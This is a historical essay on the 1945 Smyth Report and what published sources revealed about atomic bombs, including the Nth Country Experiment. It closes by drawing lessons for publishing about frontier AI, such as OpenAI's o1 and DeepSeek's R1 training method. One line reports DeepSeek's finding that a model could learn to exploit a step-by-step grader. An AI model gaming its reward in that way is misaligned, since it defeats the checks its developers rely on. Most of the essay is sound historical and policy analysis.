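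On 28 November Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that an independent commission should have complete authority over the field, subject only to Congress and the president. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at General Electric, testified after him and said that secrecy would not save the United States. He thought it had already backfired, because the Soviets should have realized that something was going on when the military refused in June to let American and British atomic scientists attend a scientific meeting in Moscow. Flerov had reasoned similarly about the missing journal articles. Time magazine doubted that the Soviets had been so perceptive, because news of the bomb seemed to have surprised them. Soviet intelligence did not need the hint, since Fuchs described the plutonium bomb to his courier in June.

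Groves answered the scientists at a public meeting in Washington on 11 December. He said the bomb was a problem for the audience's grandchildren. Almost all the scientists who had worked on it disagreed, but he thought they did not understand that the remaining difficulties were in engineering, where he considered the Soviet Union weak. He and other War Department officials also insisted that the Smyth Report revealed nothing important.

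Years of trouble at the Soviet diffusion plant later showed that Groves was right about where the difficulties lay, which supports his view that a book mostly about physics would save another country only limited time. However, he badly overestimated how long a determined government would take to overcome those difficulties.

### Whether the report revealed which methods worked

Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist who approved of publishing the report, gave the best statement of what a newcomer could gain from it. He had worked on plutonium in North America during the war and became one of the leaders of the French atomic program. He called the details in the report invaluable to any country starting atomic work, because nothing matters more in a broad research program than "knowing in advance which lines of approach can or cannot lead to success". He thought this was true even if the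 knowledge covered only basic principles.

Goldschmidt still considered publication wise on balance. He argued that if the government had said nothing about the new weapon, public demand for information would have led to leaks and careless disclosures. Chadwick, though alarmed at first, had accepted nearly the same argument in August 1945, when he agreed that an official account might protect the essential facts.

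Smyth replied in 1962, in what he said were his first published comments on whether releasing the report had been right. He called the bombing of Hiroshima "the great disclosure". He argued that scientists everywhere already knew the principles of fission and of all the separation methods the Americans later used, so once they also knew that a bomb could be made, any great industrial country could eventually make one. Secrecy could affect only how long this took. His argument is sound, but Goldschmidt was talking about how long it would take, and a country that knows several methods in principle can waste years on the wrong ones.

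The Soviet record gives this complaint some support. Kurchatov had chosen his main methods before the report came out, and Kikoin gave up the centrifuge because his own had worked badly. But the report could show them how the American choices had turned out, and it could give thousands of engineers information that only a few Soviet scientists had learned from spies. Goldschmidt's "any country" fits Sweden or Switzerland better than the Soviet Union. It does not fit France very well either, because Goldschmidt and several colleagues had brought home knowledge from their own wartime work.

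### Strauss and the complaint about technical facts

In 1947 Lewis Strauss called the publication of the Smyth Report "a serious breach of security". Strauss, a financier who had become a rear admiral during the war, was one of the first five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb project that January. He often lost votes there by four to one. According to Time's *The Atom*, he and the Commission's director of security, Rear Admiral John Gingrich, both feared that the United States was too lax about enforcing atomic secrecy.

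Truman had ordered the report's release and Tolman had checked every paragraph, so it was not a breach in the usual sense of an unauthorized disclosure. Strauss must have meant that the decision to release it was a mistake. His phrase does not refer to any particular fact, and Smyth had left out most of the facts an engineer would have wanted, including the material of the diffusion barriers, the dimensions of the Hanford reactors, the chemical used to extract plutonium and everything about implosion.

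The sentence on reactor poisoning supports Strauss best, because Groves's decision to delete it shows that the Army came to think it had revealed too much. However, the government reprinted the sentence the same year Strauss complained.

Smyth answered in 1962 that nobody should think of the report as "a blueprint for making a weapon". He named the diffusion barriers and xenon poisoning as major secrets he had left out. He was right about the barriers but only partly right about the poisoning, because the deleted sentence had mentioned the effect without naming xenon.

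Groves defended the report in his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*. He wrote that the people who knew most about the subject had almost all approved publication, and that the report had given accurate information to a "news-hungry America". The claim about approval is harder to accept than the other, because some of those people had read the text in a hurry and Chadwick had needed persuading.

The complaint did little harm to Smyth's career. He joined Strauss on the Atomic Energy Commission in 1949, and two years later agreed to serve a new five-year term. Time welcomed this and called his report "famed". It added that overly rigid security rules had driven many leading scientists out of the Commission.

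### Congress after the Soviet test

American officials, scientists and intelligence analysts had generally expected the first Soviet bomb no earlier than 1953, according to Houghton, who studied American atomic intelligence. When they learned in September 1949 that the Soviets had already tested one, many politicians wanted to know who had helped, and the Smyth Report would have been easy to blame.

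Nobody mentioned the Smyth Report when members of Congress questioned Groves that December. The members asked him about uranium, a map of Oak Ridge, and pressure from Harry Hopkins, the late adviser to President Roosevelt. George Racey Jordan, a former Army major who had served at an airfield in Great Falls, Montana, was saying publicly that uranium had gone to the Soviet Union through his base during the war. The House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Hearings Regarding Shipment of Atomic Material to the Soviet Union* (1950) record that a witness also said the map had been sent to Russia with a note on White House paper, in which the writer complained of having had "a hell of a time getting this from Groves".

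Groves confirmed one shipment, made in early 1943, of 200 pounds of uranium oxide and 220 pounds of a uranium salt. He thought his office could not have stopped it without showing the Soviets how important uranium was. The committee's investigator described a second shipment, from Canada, of 500 pounds of each, which Groves said he had learned about only from the committee. The oxide is about 85% uranium by weight and the salt, uranium nitrate, about 47%, so together the two shipments contained

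0.85 × 700 + 0.47 × 720 ≈ 930 pounds, or about 420 kilograms

The first Soviet reactor held nearly 50 tons of uranium. The American shipments would have supplied less than 1% of that, though they could have been useful for laboratory experiments. Groves made the same point by comparing them to one cup of flour in a recipe that needed three, but his comparison greatly overstated their share.

In the spring of 1943 he had also approved an order for another 500 pounds of each compound to find out whether the Soviets could locate any uranium that his own buyers had missed, but they could not. He agreed to let them buy 25 pounds of uranium metal because the Americans had not yet managed to make good metal and he wanted to know whether anyone in the country could. The Soviets got about two pounds of poor-quality metal.

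Groves denied giving anyone at the White House a map, and doubted that anyone had obtained one legitimately. If Hopkins had got hold of secret papers, Groves said, they could have come from "one of the scientists who we know were giving information to Russia". He said this eight weeks before Fuchs's arrest, but he already knew about earlier espionage at Berkeley and Chicago, and about May, who had gone to prison in 1946. He testified that he had distrusted the Soviet Union since about a month after taking charge in 1942, and that his whole security system was meant to keep it from learning anything. Yet he had recommended releasing the Smyth Report, which makes sense only if he believed that the Soviets could soon find out everything in it for themselves.

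Congress badly wanted an explanation for the Soviet bomb, but the committee ignored the report, which anyone could buy. It may have done so because it was looking for a culprit, and Groves and Truman had both openly approved the report. The committee also had a practical reason, because it had been investigating uranium sales since 1948.

### Eisenhower and the plant locations

In late 1952, President-elect Dwight Eisenhower complained that the Smyth Report had disclosed too much, including exactly where the government made its uranium-235 and plutonium.

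Eisenhower objected to other disclosures as well. In *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Hewlett and Holl write that Roy Snapp, the Commission's secretary, visited him at a golf club in Augusta, Georgia, a week after the election to tell him that the United States had just tested its first full-scale thermonuclear device. Eisenhower saw no reason to tell the Soviets anything about the tests, and accepted a brief public statement only after Snapp assured him that it repeated the wording of an earlier one. He also thought it "a crime" that the government had published maps of the restricted airspace over Hanford and other plants.

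The government named Oak Ridge, Hanford and the laboratory in New Mexico to the press on 6 August 1945, six days before it released the report. The report also described the sites, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014) notes. Groves told Congress that more than 600,000 people had worked on the project, that a very large number of them could have seen a map of Oak Ridge, and that surveys of the land there were not marked secret. According to von Hippel's *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, officials had judged it impossible to keep basic information about such large industrial projects secret. The airspace maps could not keep the locations secret either, because pilots need to know where an area is to avoid it.

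Knowing where Hanford was would not have helped Kurchatov build a reactor, but it could have helped a Soviet air force planner. Once the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a general could reasonably worry about that. Still, censoring the Smyth Report would have made almost no difference. By 1952 the Commission was also building plants that the report could not have revealed, including one on the Savannah River.

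### What changed after Fuchs's arrest

British police arrested Fuchs on 2 February 1950. His confession showed that the Smyth Report, which Americans had argued over in 1945, was a smaller leak than his espionage. By the time the Chicago scientists issued their statement, Soviet intelligence had descriptions of the plutonium bomb that went far beyond the report.

Few of these critics were blaming the report for what spies had done. Strauss complained two years before the Soviet test, so he was warning about a future danger. The congressmen of December 1949 had an early Soviet bomb to explain, but they asked about uranium shipments and White House officials. Eisenhower complained almost three years after Fuchs's arrest, and his complaint concerned the plants' vulnerability more than the Soviet bomb's origins. The Chicago scientists came closest, because they assumed that the report had given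 other countries the essential secrets, many of which spies had already passed to Moscow.

The arrest changed how people measured the damage. In 1951, when the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated how much time the Soviets had gained, it counted only what spies had given them. Smyth thought the spies' exposure removed "any doubt of the wisdom of issuing the report". He believed no one could estimate how much American publications or espionage had helped other countries, but that both probably mattered little compared with knowing the basic principles and being certain that a bomb would work.

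Soviet espionage supports the argument that the report told the Soviet leadership little that was new, but it does little to justify the decision to publish. Stimson and Truman did not know about Fuchs, so they could not have counted on the Soviets already having the information. The report could also have given new information to countries that had no spies at Los Alamos and to the many Soviet engineers who never saw a stolen document.

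Smyth also wrote that the Soviets had built a hydrogen bomb very quickly even though the United States had officially released no information about it. This shows that secrecy could not stop an experienced program with its own reactors and weapons laboratory, but the Soviets had neither in 1945. He added that by 1962 it no longer seemed very important whether secrecy could have delayed other countries by a few months, or even a year or two. That was easier to say in 1962 than in 1950, because the Korean War began ten months after the first Soviet test. If the test had come a year later, the war would have begun before the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

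### The declassification committee and restricted data

The critics of 1945 did not persuade the government to publish less. Tolman's declassification committee recommended releasing more, and Truman agreed. But the committee's task was only to sort wartime documents. Congress had to decide who would control new discoveries in peacetime.

By then Congress had turned from the May-Johnson bill to one by Senator Brien McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called restricted data for all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing material such as uranium-235 and plutonium, and using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish without harming national defense and security. A new result in these areas was therefore secret from the moment someone obtained it, even if that person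 had never worked for the government. A court could impose the death penalty on someone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States.

Smyth's release rules had also required a reason for every disclosure, but they treated a fact as safe if competent scientists generally knew it. The Act's definition had no such exception and left the decision entirely to the Commission.

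Soviet espionage influenced the senators who restricted atomic information more than the Smyth Report did. Senator Brien McMahon's original atomic energy bill had a section on disseminating information. Senators changed it to a section on controlling information after the Canadian government announced in February 1946 that it had found a Soviet spy ring, to which Alan Nunn May had belonged.

Smyth later claimed that the public debate leading to the Act could hardly have taken place if less had been known. The claim is plausible, since voters and senators could not have argued about an industry they knew nothing about. He was pleased that Congress had put civilians in charge after open debate, instead of leaving the decision to the executive. But the debate his report helped inform also produced a much stricter secrecy law than the one he had worked under.

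The new term "restricted data" soon became part of ordinary questioning in Congress. In December 1949 the counsel for the House Committee on Un-American Activities asked Groves whether more details about wartime espionage would count as restricted data, and Groves said no. But he would not say in open session how much uranium a reactor like the one in Chicago needed. He referred the members instead to a figure of about a ton that Joliot had made public for his reactor near Paris. That reactor used heavy water, so it needed far less uranium than Chicago's graphite reactor.

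## Two tests of what outsiders could work out

Smyth's release rules let him include a fact if competent scientists would surely deduce it, so the censors had to predict what outsiders could work out. They could not test their predictions before the report came out. Two groups of American physicists later tried to work out the bomb from published sources, one in 1945 as a protest against secrecy and the other in the 1960s for a government weapons laboratory.

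### The Pennsylvania seminars

In the fall of 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania gave a series of seminars on fission and the bomb. William Stephens, an assistant professor of physics, led the group of five faculty members and four graduate students. According to Wellerstein's *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012), they had worked on radar during the war, so they knew no bomb secrets and had no legal duty to keep quiet.

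By design, none of them was an expert in the subject of their lecture. Margaret Lewis, an astronomer by training, lectured on the elements beyond uranium. Knut Krieger, a chemist, covered plutonium and how to separate it from used reactor fuel, a subject Smyth had barely mentioned. Park Miller, a physicist, covered fast neutrons and the bomb.

They worked from the Smyth Report and the prewar journals, which contained a great deal about fission. JF Ptak Science Books' *Partial Bibliography on Nuclear Fission and Transuranic Elements* (2015) notes that Louis Turner, whose paper on plutonium Szilard had held back, had compiled a fission bibliography of 133 items from 1934 to 1940. Where the report was vague, the group tried to go further.

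They turned their notes into a book manuscript, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*. Gaylord Harnwell, who chaired the physics department, wrote in the introduction that any physicist, American or Russian, could have learned everything in it by reworking Smyth's report and the recent literature. In effect, he claimed that the whole manuscript would pass the censors' test of what scientists could deduce.

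The last section of chapter 11 discussed how to bring a bomb's material together. Smyth had mentioned only the gun method, but the Pennsylvania group also proposed implosion, by that name. Implosion was one of the main ideas that Groves and Conant had cut from the Los Alamos chapter of Smyth's report.

The group apparently did not know why the idea mattered. In the passage that Wellerstein quotes, they suggest compressing uranium-235, for which a gun design was good enough, and they did not know that Los Alamos had used implosion. They could not have learned from Smyth's report about the plutonium-240 that made implosion necessary.

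Wellerstein, who put the censored chapter online, suspects that apart from the general idea it shows its authors' ignorance more than their knowledge, though he says he is not a technical person. A reader replied that the whole theoretical framework was there, and that experiments and engineering remained. The authors admitted that they could not estimate the critical mass well, because the estimate depended on very good measurements of how neutrons interact with nuclei. Smyth had left nearly all such values out of his first draft, so withholding them had worked better than withholding the general idea.

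### The Army's reaction

The publisher McGraw-Hill sent the manuscript to two reviewers, who warned that the War Department would probably consider parts of it classified. The group protested at a press conference in April 1946, then agreed to let the War Department see the book.

The Manhattan Project's new Declassification Office had never reviewed work from outside the project, and it asked Los Alamos for advice. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director, saw that asking the authors to delete the passage on implosion would tell them it was important. He thought the most officials could safely request was the removal of every reference to assembly methods. He preferred that the War Department say only that the manuscript did not involve the project's work.

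Groves wanted deletions. In July his declassification chief, William Hutchinson, went to Philadelphia twice and accused the physicists of having seen secret reports, because they knew the rate of plutonium production and the word "implosion". Stephens answered that the rate came from Bohr, as quoted in The New York Times, and that the word was in Webster's dictionary. He and Miller offered to rewrite the section. Hutchinson was satisfied, but Groves insisted on cutting all of it.

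Hutchinson explained that the War Department would rather make potential enemies work out implosion for themselves. The Soviets had already learned about it from Fuchs. As Bradbury had feared, the deletion confirmed to nine people without clearances that they had found something important.

The authors agreed to the cut and asked Groves for a letter saying he did not suspect them of anything improper. He declined, writing that he "did not make or circulate any imputations".

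In January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission took over the case, and William Parsons, the naval officer who had been in charge of the bomb on the Hiroshima flight, heard about the book over a few drinks with younger members of the physics department. He found the old draft in the files and was alarmed. Parsons suspected that the authors had tried out their guesses on friends from Los Alamos and learned from their reactions which were right, which he called "a most effective and unfair form of spying". Wellerstein reports no evidence that they did this. If they had, their success would be weaker evidence of what a physicist in Moscow could have deduced alone.

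The Commission wanted to recover every copy that discussed implosion. The authors had sent out 30 or 40, and the publisher had apparently lost the list of recipients. An FBI agent suggested that Stephens rewrite the list from memory, but Stephens first wanted to know what would happen to the people on it. In February 1948 the Commission refused to approve the book. The Science Press published it later that year anyway, without the implosion section, and hardly anyone noticed. The Library of Congress has an early draft with the implosion pages torn out, and Wellerstein suspects the FBI removed them but has no proof.

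The Commission never settled whether the law on restricted data covered ideas that private citizens had worked out for themselves. In 1979 the government got a temporary injunction to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, which the activist Howard Morland had written using open sources. The appeal judges were skeptical, and the government dropped the case before they ruled.

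### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s American officials worried that many more countries would build nuclear weapons. They called this the "Nth country problem", because nobody knew how many there would be. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, began testing whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources.

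The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, to work on the experiment half-time. Robert Selden, another new PhD, joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. None of them had specialized in a field close to weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden had studied liquid helium. Selden tried to learn all he could about nuclear physics before his job interview, and found it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little he knew. He could not recall having heard of implosion, but Dobson already knew the general idea, which the Pennsylvania group had needed to guess.

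Under the rules in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the physicists could use any unclassified information they found, but had to record where it came from. They had to avoid classified material, although they needed security clearances because the law made their own designs secret. Livermore's staff played the part of the country's technicians, running calculations and supplying the results of imaginary experiments on request. All technical questions and answers were in writing, so that nobody could give a hint by looking surprised. The physicists could also assume that someone would make any part they wanted, in any material and shape.

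They also kept a list of possible leaks. Selden once heard colleagues next door drawing on a blackboard and left when he caught the word "detonation". One of them later told him that listening would probably have disqualified him from the experiment. These precautions were much better than anything the Pennsylvania group could offer against Parsons's suspicions, but the designers still worked among professional bomb builders. Dobson noticed that a casual remark could start him thinking simply because he knew the speaker was an expert.

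Livermore had expected the experiment to take a year. The designers submitted their final report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. On 10 April 1967 the laboratory told them the result of a hypothetical test, and its staff baked a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club".

Three person-years was probably more than the task required. The designers chose a plutonium implosion bomb, but wrote that they could have finished a uranium gun design much sooner. They gave economic and technical reasons for their choice, but also admitted that implosion seemed the more "challenging and hence appealing problem". F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

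### The verdict and the missing pages

Livermore judged the experiment a success. Dobson recalled that Frank, the weapons designer who had coordinated the technical correspondence, told the team their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, cites this recollection and a notice in which the State Department called the design workable.

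Eby and Germain were more critical. They found that Livermore's calculations, made with computer programs the designers did not have, disagreed with some of the designers' figures, and they thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History concluded from this, in *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), that outsiders could not tell whether the design would have worked. It quoted Wellerstein's observation that nothing in the 1967 summary implied that anyone except the designers expected it to work.

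*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), which was released later, makes that reading hard to maintain. It records Frank telling officials that the fact of the experiment's success was unclassified. The reviewers' criticism can also be correct, because a bomb could miss its predicted yield by a wide margin and still destroy much of a city. But outsiders cannot check how large the discrepancy was, because the Energy Department has withheld the figures.

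Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore was selective in hiring researchers, and Frank put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

The most useful document for judging the effects of publication would be the designers' bibliography. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) reports that the Energy Department withheld all of it when releasing part of the summary in 1995. Censorship might have stopped the designers if they depended on a few revealing publications, but hardly if they put together thousands of harmless ones, and outsiders cannot tell which they did without the bibliography. The designers' full report is also still secret. In reply to a request posted on the public-records site MuckRock as *UCRL-50239*, officials said that they had found the report but that a declassification review would take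 "quite a long time".

The 1969 document lists questions that officials asked at briefings. One was what the designers would tell their spies to steal, given what they had learned. Their answer would be directly relevant to how much Fuchs helped the Soviet Union, but the censors removed it.

### Comparing the tests with the Soviet program

The Pennsylvania group is the closer comparison, because it used much the same literature as Soviet physicists at almost the same time. If nine newcomers could think of implosion within months, Khariton and Zeldovich would very likely have thought of it without Fuchs. They would still have lacked his warning that a gun design would not work with plutonium. The spies' most valuable information about the bomb was therefore probably the reason for using implosion and the details of a working design, rather than the idea of implosion itself.

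The Nth Country Experiment went much further than the Pennsylvania seminars, developing the idea into a detailed design. This suggests that a capable Soviet team could eventually have produced one without spies, but it is a poor guide to how long that would have taken. Dobson and Selden had access to computers and to a large literature on explosives, shock waves and nuclear physics that had appeared since 1945. Khariton's laboratory had to measure much of this for itself, but it had many more people and could do real experiments.

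The consequences of failure also differed. Soviet designers feared for their lives, while Dobson and Selden recalled putting off some requests to the committee because they were "reluctant to appear more foolish than necessary".

Both American groups knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Groves said in 1945 that the big secret was "that the thing went off", and Dobson and Selden listed this knowledge among their advantages over wartime Los Alamos. Neither test can show how long outsiders would have needed without that knowledge.

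A design on paper also leaves out skills that people learn only by doing the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that such knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. Livermore's early history supports them. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests failed, one of them so weak that it left the test tower standing. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, attributes the failures to inexperience, but adds that the designers were also trying unfamiliar materials and methods. The Soviets avoided some of that risk by copying a tested bomb.

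Neither group had to make any plutonium or uranium-235. Frank said Livermore had deliberately set this problem aside, although it was the first one a new nuclear power would face. The 1967 summary estimated that a plutonium plant would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred workers. Running it for a year would take roughly a hundred times as much labor as Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden had spent on the design. The two tests thus concern bomb design, the subject on which Smyth had published least. Nobody ran a similar test on plutonium production, on which his report gave much more information.

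## What the case suggests for publishing about frontier AI

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models of their time, have to decide what to publish about their training methods. Like Smyth and Groves, they have some readers who need the information to hold them to account and others who would use it to catch up.

### Theories of harmful disclosure

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard, while the general idea of using fission in a bomb is an idea hazard. Bostrom added that merely demonstrating that a bomb is possible can help others build one. An attention hazard arises when someone points out one dangerous idea among many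 that are already public. Clumsy censorship can create this hazard, as Groves risked when he deleted the sentence on reactor poisoning from only some editions.

In Bostrom's terms, information that something is possible, or about which route was chosen, is mostly an idea hazard, while engineering details are data hazards. Bostrom set out only to catalogue the harms, so he does not say when the benefits of publishing outweigh them.

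Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than people trying to prevent misuse. Much depends on whether the would-be attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A rough way to express this is

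benefit = a × (1 − d)

The benefit of a publication to a reader is a(1 − d), where a is the chance that the reader can apply the knowledge and d is the chance that the reader would have got it without the publication. The choice of graphite for a reactor is one example, with invented numbers. For Kurchatov, a and d might both be 0.9, which gives a benefit of 0.09. For a Soviet engineer who never saw the intelligence, a might be 0.6 and d only 0.1, which gives 0.54. A country with no nuclear physicists would gain almost nothing, because a would be close to zero. Smyth's release rules dealt mainly with d and did not distinguish between readers.

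Defenders gain from publication only if a defense exists. Publishing software flaws tends to improve security because a software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to everyone. In Shevlane and Dafoe's nuclear example, by contrast, publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but would not have helped them build better bunkers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. AI misuse often exploits ordinary habits that a software update can't fix, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

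They also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, everything gets published. They thought researchers should ask themselves what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), worried most about a race in which developers take greater risks to be first. Sharing code and scientific results could narrow the leader's advantage and leave it less time for precautions, while sharing safety techniques was more plausibly good for everyone. He also noted that companies do open research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the ability to understand and use other people's results. Soviet physicists had built this capacity before the war.

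### Nuclear secrecy as a model for AI

Scholars who apply nuclear history to AI disagree about secrecy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. In one, Katja Grace found that Szilard's campaign for secrecy had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving little time for safety work, so he opposed putting that work off until just before such AI arrives. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage deliberation within an organization and the trust that cooperation requires.

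These lessons come from Szilard's campaign and from espionage. The Smyth Report is arguably a closer precedent for an AI company, because Smyth and Groves controlled the information and chose how much to release.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers classifying AI research under rules like those in the Atomic Energy Act. Its example of successful secrecy is the measurement of carbon's neutron absorption, which it calls probably the most important result that physicists voluntarily withheld. But circumstances unusually favored secrecy in that case. Few people knew the number, and the Germans got their own measurement wrong, whereas a company that gets an AI training method wrong can usually change it and try again.

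*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes the narrower suggestion that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of "high-risk algorithmic secrets", such as ways to train powerful models with fewer resources. It notes that companies increasingly keep such methods secret for commercial reasons, and recommends studying how the Manhattan Project protected its information.

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* draws the opposite lesson. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The essay notes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and predicts that the Chinese government will find out about American AI projects even if the American public does not. This is a good argument against hiding a project's existence, but a weaker one against hiding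 its details, because Soviet engineers still had to develop their own diffusion barriers.

### What OpenAI and DeepSeek gave their rivals

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the announcement, reported results on a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. The results showed that this approach could work, and outsiders could check because OpenAI released a preview version the same day.

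OpenAI also disclosed its general method, large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Its charts showed that o1's accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think about each problem. OpenAI withheld the training problems, the reward system, the algorithm and the amount of computing used. It also hid o1's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason, since a rival could have trained its own model on the text.

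Rivals therefore knew the general idea but not which version of it had worked. Many outsiders guessed that OpenAI had graded each step of the model's reasoning, a method it had published research on in 2023, or had searched through a tree of possible steps.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, with a paper explaining how it had trained it. For an initial version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded only correct final answers and a required format. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the algorithm compared every answer with the rest of its group:

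A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reward for one answer, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and A is how strongly the training encourages that answer. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. DeepSeek did not need a second large model to judge the answers, which saved much computing. During training, R1-Zero's score on the same mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%.

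DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed. When it tried grading individual steps, it had trouble defining a step and judging whether one was correct, and the model could learn to exploit the grader. Tree search had to deal with far more possible continuations than it would in chess. DeepSeek cautioned that other developers might still get these methods to work. Even so, Goldschmidt had valued this kind of knowledge in the Smyth Report.

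The paper also gave smaller developers with little money a reason to copy a strong model instead of repeating the whole process. A model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 47% on the exam when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on examples written by R1. DeepSeek made copying easy by releasing R1's weights, the values of all its parameters, for anyone to download. It did not release its training data or full training code, and within days the company Hugging Face started a public project to reconstruct them.

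OpenAI's disclosure probably helped DeepSeek, but it is hard to say how much. DeepSeek had published its algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and it showed a preview of R1 about ten weeks after the announcement. It may already have been working on reasoning, in which case o1 mainly confirmed that the effort was worth expanding. Other leading companies probably learned less from DeepSeek's paper than everyone else did. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a similar method at almost the same time, also without tree search or step-by-step grading. University groups and smaller companies could benefit more, because they were able to follow the method but might not have found it soon on their own.

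DeepSeek finished its model four months after OpenAI showed that such a model was possible, while the Soviet Union took four years after the Smyth Report to test a bomb. But DeepSeek started with a strong model and the chips to train it, whereas Kurchatov had no working reactor and no plutonium in August 1945.

### Anthropic's figures on computing

In late 2026 the leading companies began publishing data that they had long kept secret. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave OpenAI's figures for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure, called loss or log-perplexity, is the average of

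−ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

Pachocki wanted companies to adopt common limits on such measures and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. He acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

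Outsiders quickly learned more from the data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. A fall of 0.15 that would have taken almost seven years at the old rate now takes about one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as confirmation that developers can still gain from pretraining. A rival deciding where to spend its money could conclude the same, even though OpenAI had not explained how it achieved the improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement, but doubted that it was.

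Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and explained that loss alone would make a poor limit, partly because it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures from the article that show how valuable OpenAI's reasoning method had been. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on a capability index and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5, with a much better loss of 0.876, scored 137. A rival could have spent a great deal on pretraining alone and still ended up behind o1.

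Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it averages 40% of that, 25,000 of them would need

10²⁶ / (25,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds

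or nearly four months. This is a large project, but many companies and governments could afford it.

The public learned from the disclosure that some of its safeguards are in the wrong place. California's SB 53, a law on AI safety, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so most of the year's Claude models would fall outside the definition. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the figure bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more, and that what matters is how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. Both points are reasonable, and neither user could have made them as precisely without the disclosure.

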